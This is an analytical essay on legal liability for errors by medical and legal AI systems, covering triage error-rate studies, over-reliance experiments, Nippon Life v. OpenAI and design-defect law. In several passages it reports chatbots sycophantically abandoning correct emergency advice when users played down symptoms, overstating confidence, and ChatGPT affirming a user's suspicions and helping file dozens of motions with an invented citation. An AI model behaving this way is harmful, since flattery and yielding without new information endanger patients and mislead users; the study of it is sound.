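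In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from early 2026: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the basic version of each vignette and varied how they asked about it.

| How the models received and answered the four emergency vignettes | Under-triage |
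|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 17% |
| Same facts in a patient's words, answer in ordinary prose | 50% |
| Same facts in a patient's words, answer by letter | 21% |

Every "miss" in the prose answers was advice to see a doctor the same day, often with an instruction to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high or the wheezing came back. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also scored the prose answers, and they counted this advice as answer C. The physician who checked a sample thought C was the right answer to the asthma case. It is hard to call an answer an advisory error when physicians can't agree that it is wrong.

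The replication doesn't rule out the errors reported for ChatGPT Health, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the underlying kind of model and not OpenAI's product. But it does show that the 52% isn't comparable with the English nurses' 1.7%. The nurses' rate covers all callers, whereas the chatbot's covers only difficult emergencies. The nurses' 16.4% among very urgent patients is a better comparison, although those patients had many different illnesses.

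Newer models have done better, though on different questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, scored 150 answers about breathing problems from each of three chatbots. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In the high-risk scenarios, they under-triaged in 4, 8 and 11 answers out of 50, respectively. Four errors in 50 is consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. These models are no longer the newest, and comparable triage rates for the latest ones don't seem to exist yet.

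### What happens when real people do the typing

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was an internet search or their own knowledge.

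Given the full scenario, the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group without the models. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

Part of the problem was that people left out important facts, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models also gave inconsistent answers. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, the user often didn't pick it out from the others. Exam scores and tests in which another language model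 played the patient predicted almost none of this.

All three models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. But the study still shows that the phrase "the system's error rate" is ambiguous. A developer could report 94.9% and a claimant 34.5%, and both could be describing the same model accurately.

In long conversations, chatbots can also abandon advice that was correct. In *SIM-UT* (2026), triage chatbots talked to simulated patients and correctly recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in children. The patients then played down the symptoms with remarks like "literally just a tiny amount", and the chatbots withdrew their advice even though they had received no new medical information. A test that stopped after the first answer would have scored these chatbots as correct. Customer ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because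 someone who hopes to stay at home will probably like being told that it's fine.

Users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to warn them of errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence "high" for 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

### Trials with patients

Randomised trials avoid most of these problems because they count what happened to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial, which ran at 16 Kenyan clinics from April to July 2025. The 103 clinical officers who took part saw patients with or without an AI assistant that commented on their notes as they wrote. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere.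 Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw figures were slightly worse with AI, but neither difference was statistically significant. Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer than failures, and the researchers report that detecting a modest difference in them would take more than 100,000 patients.

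Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022. Two radiologists read each scan in the control group. In the other group, AI was used to select which scans needed two radiologists and to mark suspicious areas. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

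The trial's main measure was the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which the radiologists will have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The trial established that AI wasn't appreciably worse on this measure, but not that it was better. By the formula above, confirming a difference that small would take nearly 600,000 women in each group.

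By the time the results of such a trial are published, the software has usually changed. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with the newer 2.1 on past scans. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the share was about 45% with both versions.

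### Doctors with AI and over-reliance

A doctor with a good AI system may not outperform the system alone, or even a doctor without it. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with ordinary reference tools had a median score of 74%, and those who also had GPT-4 scored 76%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians with AI didn't clearly beat AI alone.

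In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered skin-disease questions alone, then saw an answer with citations from CORA, a system built on the model Llama-4 Scout, and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had always copied its answer.

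Always copying CORA's answer would be over-reliance, which Chanda and colleagues also measured. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them. When they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but when at least one citation seemed to support it, they did so in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, but the difference is very large. Adding citations as a safety measure may make wrong answers more persuasive as well as right ones.

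The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced a larger effect. Sánchez adds that experience helped only partly, since very experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. But the "AI" in that experiment was fake, and the researchers made it wrong in 12 of 40 test cases after ten correct suggestions in a row. The result shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often a real system misleads them.

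People can also over-rely on AI by not looking for what it misses. In a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, median sensitivity on cancers that the AI failed to flag was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Training doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those given deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those given good advice, though the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In another experiment, the same wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians believed it came from a human expert. People seem to defer to confident advice in general, and AI systems give a lot of it.

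Clinicians in Kenya apparently ignored the assistant's good advice far more often than they followed its bad advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and judged only 42 unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 195 of the 1,000 and ignored 232.

AI may change the human error rate that courts want to compare it with. In four Polish centres, experienced doctors doing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine there and 22.4% afterwards. The study covered only the three months before and the three months after, so something else may explain the drop. If AI did cause it, a developer could meet a human standard partly because its system had made doctors worse at the task.

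### Invented citations and wrong news answers

In law, the simplest factual error is citing a case that doesn't exist, which is easy to check. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues reported putting about 200 legal questions to commercial research tools in 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if its source didn't support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of answers, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%, and GPT-4 without a legal database in about 43%. Most of these errors were subtler than an invented case. The researchers didn't test lawyers on the same questions.

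The usual source on false citations in lawyers' filings is a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, which had collected hundreds of court decisions about AI-invented material by the end of 2025. It shows that lawyers file false citations, but no one can calculate an error rate from it, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed.

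For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. This is not a rate of factual errors, since 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, while 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions. The journalists did not grade their own articles by the same rules, so the study has no human rate to compare with these figures.

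Scores on benchmarks of short factual questions depend on how "I don't know" is counted. On one such benchmark, SimpleQA, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that its older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got slightly fewer right, 22%, but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the rest. The older model ranks higher by correct answers, but the newer one is safer for someone who might rely on a wrong answer and be hurt by it. Because these are 2025 models and OpenAI chose questions that were hard for models, these results can't be used to estimate how often chatbots mislead their users in late 2026.

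### What a court can do with an error rate

Published rates are most useful for showing what a developer knew or should have known. A report that ChatGPT Health may underrate asthma attacks has been public since February 2026, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that a later failure of that kind was unforeseeable. The report applies less directly to the pastor's case. Tech Justice Law argues in the complaint that Winters's experience fits early scientific findings that ChatGPT products routinely miss high-risk emergencies, which presumably refers to this test. But Winters used GPT-4o and fell ill in July 2025, six months before ChatGPT Health existed. He also exchanged several hundred messages, whereas the test used single prompts. The evidence about chatbots backing down over several turns seems closer to his situation, though it doesn't come from tests of GPT-4o with him either.

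A hospital can't be expected to notice an AI system's high error rate on its own. Sánchez reports that hundreds of American hospitals used a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outside researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time. The developer, or a large deployer, is in a much better position to measure the error rate.

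Error rates mostly don't show how many of a system's errors a competent person would have avoided. Cases under Abbott's rule depend on that number, which is 250 out of 300 in the invented example. To find it, researchers have to give the same cases to the system and to people, and publish how their errors overlap. The counts from Chanda and colleagues come close to this. Of the 92 decisions that CORA got wrong, the physician had got 48 right, and of the 215 that the physician got wrong, CORA got 171 right. CORA was much more accurate overall (87.5% against 70.8%), but the physician had avoided about half of its errors, which a court could not tell from the two accuracy rates alone.

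For a single injured caller, an expert could more easily find out what nurses would have advised by giving her exact words to a panel of nurses who don't know what happened to her. If twenty nurses all said to call an ambulance, their answers would give the court more information about her case than data from 15,700 other callers.

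## The professional standard for AI advice and for professionals who use AI

When a patient sues a nurse or a doctor, courts already rely on evidence much like that panel's, because the professional standard compares the defendant with competent colleagues. In a case involving AI, a court could apply that standard to the system's advice, to a doctor or lawyer who relied on the system, or to the engineers who built it. These three choices would lead to very different results.

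### Bolam, Bolitho and American customary care

The English test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam dislocated both hips and fractured his pelvis during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without a relaxant drug. Some doctors used relaxants, and others avoided them because the drugs had risks too. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did, even if other doctors would have done something else, and the jury found for the hospital.

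On its own, this rule would let doctors protect one another by agreeing on a bad practice. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added a safeguard. A two-year-old boy who had trouble breathing suffered brain damage after a hospital doctor failed to come. The health authority's expert said that a competent doctor who did come might still have decided against putting a tube into his airway. The House of Lords accepted this, but held that a judge can reject professional opinion that doesn't withstand logical analysis, though it expected that to happen rarely. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co says *Bolam* is likely to remain central when English patients sue over AI.

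*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) calls the American version the customary care standard. The jury decides only whether the professional departed from the profession's customs, not whether those customs were sensible. The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* would have done much better under this rule, since few of their competitors supplied radios. Expert witnesses normally have to establish the custom, except on matters of common knowledge. For example, a jury probably doesn't need an expert to know that cough syrup is the wrong advice for someone who is coughing up blood and can't breathe. In many states, a member of the profession must also sign a "certificate of merit" before a court will hear the claim.

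Choi stresses that customary care can be a higher or a lower standard than ordinary care, because a profession may demand more or less of its members than a jury would. Courts defer to customary care because some patients die and some clients lose their cases even when the professional does good work, and jurors too easily blame the professional afterwards.

This deference may be weakening. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, describe both American and German law as moving from custom towards what a competent physician would do in the circumstances. The two countries still differ over who decides. American jurors choose between experts hired by each side, while German courts routinely appoint independent experts, whose opinions are often decisive.

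### Judging System A like a nurse

Suppose a court judged each of System A's answers as it would judge a nurse's. If the callers have similar complaints and everyone with a good claim sues, the totals for 100,000 enquiries are as follows.

| Per 100,000 enquiries | Nurses | System A |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors | 500 | 300 |
| Errors below competent practice | 125 | 250 |
| Errors a competent nurse would also have made | 375 | 50 |
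| Total harm | $10 million | $6 million |
| Damages under the professional standard | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Harm that callers bear themselves | $7.5 million | $1 million |

System A harms 200 fewer people, but the damages are twice as high. Abbott's rule, which also judges the individual answer, produces the same total. A hospital that replaced its nurses with System A and had to pay the damages itself would owe an extra $2.5 million, so a developer could understandably call the standard a penalty on safety.

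But the penalty works out at $25 per enquiry, so the hospital still saves money by switching if System A is at least that much cheaper than a nurse. Callers benefit too, because fewer of them get hurt and most of those who do are compensated.

The standard would also encourage the developer to buy the $1 million fix, even if no caller could prove that leaving it out was careless. A competent nurse would have made only 50 of System A's errors, so the developer would have to pay for at least 50 of the 100 errors that the fix prevents. The fix would therefore save between $1 million and $2 million in damages.

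But the professional standard never requires more than the profession can manage. Even if the developer could cheaply make System A recognise the other 50 emergencies, this standard would give it no reason to. A court would have to examine the developer's own care, as in ordinary negligence.

*Bolam*'s tolerance of disagreement is also poorly suited to AI. Suppose some competent nurses send people with a certain kind of headache to hospital and others tell them to wait until morning. A nurse normally follows one practice and can explain why. System A might give both answers on the same afternoon to two callers who described the headache in slightly different words. Each answer would pass *Bolam* on its own because a responsible body of nurses supports it, although no nurse would alternate between them. Under *Bolitho*, a judge could address this by asking whether there was any logical basis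 for treating the two callers differently.

A court judging a general chatbot would first have to decide which profession's standard to apply. *Bolam* applies to someone who exercises a special skill and professes to have it, so the company's description of its product is important. A company that sells System A as a replacement for a nurse line is clearly professing a nurse's skill. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a doctor, but a denial in the terms of service should count for little if the chatbot then behaves like a doctor for several hundred messages. Some legislators would rather settle the matter with bills on chatbots that pose as professionals.

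### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, which *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) dates to 4 March 2026, concerns whether a chatbot may do a lawyer's job at all. In January 2024, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life and signed a release. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out what Nippon says happened next. About a year later, she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her the release ruled it out. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT agreed she had, so she fired her lawyers and used the chatbot to draft a motion to reopen the case.

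The complaint lists 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. After the court refused to reopen the case, she used ChatGPT to start a second lawsuit. Kalish puts the total at more than 60 filings, which allegedly included an invented citation and unsupported accusations against one of Nippon's in-house lawyers.

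Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence. It wants $10 million in punitive damages and a permanent ban on ChatGPT giving legal advice, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*. The National Law Review points out that the abuse-of-process claim doesn't require the court to decide whether an AI system can practise law.

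Illinois lets people represent themselves, but an unlicensed friend who did for Dela Torre what ChatGPT allegedly did would break the law. Kalish finds it odd that Nippon relies on the Attorney Act, which dates from the 1800s and was aimed at unlicensed individuals. A 1917 statute bars corporations from providing legal services and looks like a more obvious fit, but Nippon didn't plead it.

OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and doesn't practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). It also argued that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT. In its filings, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that improves access to justice, but also as a text predictor that can't have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's claims require. Nippon replied that OpenAI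 is responsible for its tool and that the relevant intent is OpenAI's. The case was still pending in October 2026.

OpenAI's descriptions of its AI as helpful and as having no intentions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, since both are true of a legal textbook. The comparison is limited, though, because a textbook can't read a client's letters and tell her that her lawyer is deceiving her.

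Even if Nippon wins on the licence, the ruling will have little to do with accuracy. Kalish quotes an 1841 Illinois decision in which the court explained the licensing rule as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". The rule is meant to prevent errors, but it applies whether or not there are any. ChatGPT would break it by drafting 60 perfect motions, but a licensed lawyer wouldn't break it by filing an invented citation. According to PYMNTS, Nippon acknowledges in its complaint that ChatGPT can pass a bar exam. If System A needed a nursing licence and had none, it would be advising all 100,000 callers unlawfully, including the 99,700 it didn't harm.

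New York's highest court made the same distinction in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), where a woman became paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor. The court held that the missing licence didn't show that he had treated her carelessly. (New York later changed this rule for people who practise medicine without authorisation.)

The professional standard would address the advice more directly. Dela Torre's lawyer read the release and told her she couldn't reopen the case. If competent lawyers agree with him, ChatGPT's encouragement was an error in advice. But that finding would help Dela Torre more than Nippon, because lawyers generally owe a duty of care to their clients, not to their clients' opponents.

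### Doctors and lawyers who rely on AI

When a professional passes on a system's wrong answer, the professional standard applies without any need to decide what the system is. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce treats AI as a tool, and professionals must choose and use their tools with reasonable skill and care. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes much of what the taskforce thinks this involves:

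- **Choosing.** A professional should investigate a system before using it for clients, especially if it is new or comes from an untested provider, and make sure that somebody has tested it enough for the task.
- **Checking.** Anyone who fails to oversee the system's output "is likely to be found negligent". Oversight may include looking for errors and biases.
- **Explaining.** Professionals must be able to tell clients, at least in broad terms, how the AI works.

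A solicitor who puts confidential information into an insecure system is also very likely to be in breach of duty. In each case, expert evidence and guidance from professional bodies would help the court decide what was reasonable. Clyde & Co advises clinicians to record why they used a chatbot, what they typed, and why they agreed with the answer.

Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that an NHS trust can't delegate its duty to its patients, so it remains liable for a defective diagnostic tool even if the developer caused the defect. The trust can then seek a contribution from the developer.

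Professionals can also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce's examples include a radiologist who doesn't use an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours, an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could review, and a solicitor who doesn't advise a client to consider an AI tool for searching a very large set of documents. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* adds that the standard rises as once-rare tools become normal.

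*Bolam* would protect a radiologist who works without AI for as long as a responsible body of radiologists does the same. The invented example shows when *Bolitho* might remove that protection. Competent nurses working alone would make 375 harmful errors per 100,000 enquiries. If they also consulted System A, and sent a caller to hospital whenever either identified a danger, only the 50 errors they share would remain. Refusing that help would be hard to justify logically unless the extra false alarms did too much damage.

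Real nurses wouldn't achieve the full improvement, because people sometimes abandon a correct answer when a system gives a different one. This tendency is also the main difficulty with the duty to check. A solicitor can look up a citation in minutes, so it is fair to blame one who didn't. A radiologist who sees nothing on a scan can look again, but may have no way of finding out why the software produced a different result.

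This difficulty is one reason Selbst expects injured patients to go uncompensated. Many of these tools are useful because they find patterns that people can't recognise, so their users often can't tell a mistake from a success, and human attention is also limited.

Selbst doesn't want to solve this by moving every claim to the manufacturer, because professionals could then escape their duties by "buying a fancier computer". He would at least require developers to make AI systems transparent and interpretable. In England, the 1987 Act often makes a product claim difficult anyway. In the United States, the RISE Act, a bill, would protect some developers from liability when professionals use their systems.

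The opposite danger is that courts will blame professionals for errors they couldn't have caught. A duty of oversight creates this danger if judges or jurors assume that a careful person would have noticed the mistake.

### Experiments with mock jurors

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues on how jurors might treat radiologists. More than 1,300 members of the public considered lawsuits against radiologists who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI, and the others varied whether the AI had found the problem and whether participants learned how often it was wrong. The university gives these results for the brain bleed:

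| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often it misses things | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed every time. The difference between 56% and 50% could be chance, but the other differences are large.

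Some of the extra blame radiologists receive when the AI was right is reasonable. A radiologist who has received a warning knows more than one who hasn't, and ought to look again. But the participants also knew that this warning was correct. If only 1 in 20 of a system's warnings points to a real bleed, a radiologist who dismisses one will usually be right, and jurors who hear only about the exception will be misled. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and that evidence of its errors makes them more sympathetic to radiologists. Defence lawyers will presumably want to present such evidence.

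In a follow-up, 282 participants judged a case in which the AI flagged the scan but the radiologist still found no bleed. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% saw a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI's warning, compared with about 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. An independent first reading is good practice if it stops the AI from influencing the radiologist, but here it made no difference to the patient, so jurors may be rewarding visible effort.

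Tacconelli and colleagues tested treatment decisions instead. Participants read about a doctor who gave a woman with ovarian cancer either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, after an AI system had recommended one of the two. She was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. These are the average ratings from 1,202 American adults:

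| Dose the doctor gave | The AI recommended it | The AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Agreement between the AI's advice and the doctor's choice added 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor chose, and giving the standard dose added 0.29. Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would punish doctors for following unusual AI advice, but in this study a doctor who followed such advice did no worse than one who rejected it. The study replicated the findings of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used the same design with 2,000 American adults.

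Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, who are closer to the experts German courts rely on. The physicians rated a doctor who accepted standard advice at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31. They showed no clear preference for nonstandard advice, but the sample was small. The data are compatible with an advantage of up to 0.67 points for accepting nonstandard advice, nearly as large as the difference for standard advice.

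None of these participants heard expert witnesses or argued with other jurors, and in England a judge would normally decide the case. Still, the experiments suggest that doctors are safer from blame when they agree with the AI. That is an unfortunate incentive if the main reason to keep a doctor involved is to catch the AI's mistakes.

### AI developers as a profession

Choi's proposal concerns the people who build AI systems. A court would compare a developer's work with the customs of other developers, much as it compares a surgeon with other surgeons. Choi would treat an occupation as a profession in this sense if it meets three conditions:

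1. Its members have to use a lot of judgment because the science is uncertain.
2. Some bad outcomes are unavoidable for that reason.
3. Society needs the service even though it sometimes causes harm.

Licences, degrees and prestige don't matter. American courts began deferring to doctors when medicine had little prestige and doctors were fighting among themselves.

In earlier work, Choi argued that ordinary software developers meet all three conditions. It is less clear whether AI developers do. They choose a network's structure and training settings largely by trial and error, which takes judgment, but they often reuse other people's choices, software and data. Their work may also be easier to test. Conventional software can fail without warning on one unusual input, whereas an AI model approximates a pattern, so testing it on a good sample of new cases gives some idea of how it will perform.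 Choi therefore thinks experts may eventually agree on sound practice. But bad outcomes are certain to occur, because no model matches the world exactly.

The remaining condition is that society needs the service, and in 2024 Choi doubted that AI met it. The comparison is with early aviation. In 1938 the American Law Institute's summary of tort law classed flying as an ultrahazardous activity, partly because it wasn't yet a common or essential way to travel, and strict liability applied. As flying became safer and more ordinary, that rule faded. Choi would start AI developers on strict liability too, and later move them to one of the other rules. For System A without the $1 million fix, the possibilities are:

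| Situation | Choi's preferred rule | What the developer would owe |
|---|---|---|
| AI services are not yet essential | Strict liability | $6 million |
| They are essential, and experts agree on sound practice | Ordinary reasonable care | At most $2 million, for the 100 callers whom the fix would have protected |
| They are essential, and sound practice is still a matter of judgment | Customary care | Nothing, if other developers also leave out such fixes |

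The argument for strict liability has weakened since Choi made it. If a radiologist can be negligent for working without AI, it is hard to argue that radiology doesn't need AI. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, some of whom presumably had no other help.

Agreed testing standards look less likely for chatbots than Choi's account of testing suggests. Choi acknowledges that a system that generates new answers is much harder to test than one that sorts images into categories, and that systems often do worse in use than in tests. The same model can perform very well when researchers type in the full case and poorly when patients describe their own symptoms. If experts can't agree on which test counts, Choi's reasoning leads to customary care as the standard.

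That rule would be generous to developers, because the few companies building the leading models would largely set their own standard, and a jury couldn't reject it. Choi recognizes this problem and asks whether an occupation should govern itself when many of its leading members say self-governance can't work. A version of *Bolitho* would help, because a judge could then reject a custom of leaving out a fix that costs half as much as the harm it prevents.

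Professional status would also have drawbacks for developers. Choi notes that American professionals can't use a contract to waive malpractice liability, so a developer could no longer rely on its terms of service to avoid it. A court could also treat the ethical principles that AI companies have published as evidence of the profession's customs, if developers actually followed them.

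## Design defect and the safer system that could have been built

In a design defect claim, the claimant has to show that the system itself was less safe than it should have been. It doesn't matter whether other developers would have left out the same fix. American courts have two tests for this. In one, the risk-utility test, they compare the system with a safer version that the developer could have built.

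### The two tests in Barker v. Lull

California lets claimants use either test. The rule comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), in which Ray Barker was lifting lumber on sloping ground with a high-lift loader. The load shifted, he scrambled out, and falling lumber hit him. He argued that the loader needed outriggers to steady it, among other things. The Supreme Court of California held that a jury could find a design defective in either of two ways:

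1. **Consumer expectations.** The claimant shows that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when somebody used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, and that this caused the injury.
2. **Risk and utility.** The claimant shows that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what new problems it would have created.

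Under the second test, California makes the manufacturer justify its design. In many other states, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, which is also the rule in the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law. This difference matters for AI because the developer usually has most of the evidence about what a change to its model would cost and what else it would affect.

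California limits the consumer-expectations test, which seems easier for claimants to meet. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a wheel broke loose in a collision and crushed the floor of a car into the driver's feet. The court held that jurors should use this test only when they know from everyday experience how safe the product ought to be. Ordinary drivers don't know how a car's floor should behave in a crash, so such a case needs experts and the risk-utility test.

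The woman who was told to take cough syrup while coughing up blood could probably use the consumer-expectations test, since jurors can recognize that the answer was unacceptable without an engineer's testimony. In a case where the only symptom is a tender groin, jurors would probably need medical evidence, and a judge might allow only the risk-utility test.

### Is System A defective?

Under the risk-utility test, a court would compare System A with the same system after the $1 million fix. The result depends on whether the fix has side effects.

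| Per year | The fix has no side effects | The fix also sends healthy people to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost of the fix | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cost of needless hospital visits | none | $1.5 million |
| Total burden | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| Is System A defective without the fix? | Yes | No |

If a needless visit costs $1,500, the second column corresponds to 1,000 needless visits, or one for every hundred callers. The fix would be worthwhile only if it caused fewer than about 670 such visits.

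Like Learned Hand's formula, this test doesn't use the nurses' error rate, so System A can be defective even if it is safer than the nurses, and it can pass even if it is more dangerous, provided no worthwhile improvement existed. In Barker's case, nobody had to decide whether the loader was safer than carrying lumber by hand.

In a design defect case, unlike a negligence case, the jury judges the product rather than the company's conduct. In *Barker*, the court allowed jurors to use hindsight, so a manufacturer could lose over a danger it had no reason to foresee. The American Law Institute's version of the test counts only foreseeable risks, which brings it very close to negligence.

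As in negligence, a finding of defect would help only the 100 callers the fix would have protected, and each would have to show that she was one of them.

The woman with the cough could lose under the risk-utility test, either because the fix wouldn't have changed her answer or because it caused too many needless hospital visits. She could still win under the consumer-expectations test, which doesn't require a worthwhile fix. Human performance also matters indirectly under this test, because if a hospital introduces System A as the replacement for its nurse line, callers will expect it to recognise the emergencies that a nurse would.

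### Alternative designs for a trained model

An engineer can add outriggers to a loader without changing the rest of the machine. Retraining a language model to be more careful about chest pain, however, may also change its answers about headaches, because all its answers depend on the same set of numbers, which the developer adjusts in training.

A developer can add a refusal rule without retraining the model, by having separate software check the conversation and block certain answers. In the Winters complaint, Tech Justice Law argues that OpenAI already had the means to do this, because ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics and stops the conversation. That shows OpenAI can stop a conversation, but a request for lyrics is much easier to recognise than an embolism among months of complaints about dizziness and digestion.

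A referral prompt is less drastic than a refusal. The system keeps answering, so the user loses less information, but it tells anyone with certain symptoms to see a doctor or call an ambulance. The developer still has to decide which symptoms trigger the prompt. If the list is too long, it will cause the needless hospital visits in the second column.

A claimant could also propose a different training objective. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. A model can therefore become sycophantic, flattering users and giving way when they object. *AI in Health Care* (2026), a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update because it was excessively sycophantic. A claimant could cite the withdrawal as proof that OpenAI knew how to make a less agreeable model, though OpenAI could cite it as proof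 that it had already dealt with the problem.

A newer model is perhaps the most obvious alternative, but a court would normally ask what was feasible when the company supplied the product. ArentFox Schiff also reports that in May 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant and said it had cut factual problems in health answers by 71%. Winters fell ill ten months earlier. The date of supply is simple to identify for a loader, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers supplies it again every day. It seems fair, then, to compare GPT-4o with the models and safeguards OpenAI could have used in June 2025, not only those from its release in May 2024. California also lets jurors in strict liability cases hear about improvements a manufacturer made after the accident, which federal courts generally don't allow as proof of a defect.

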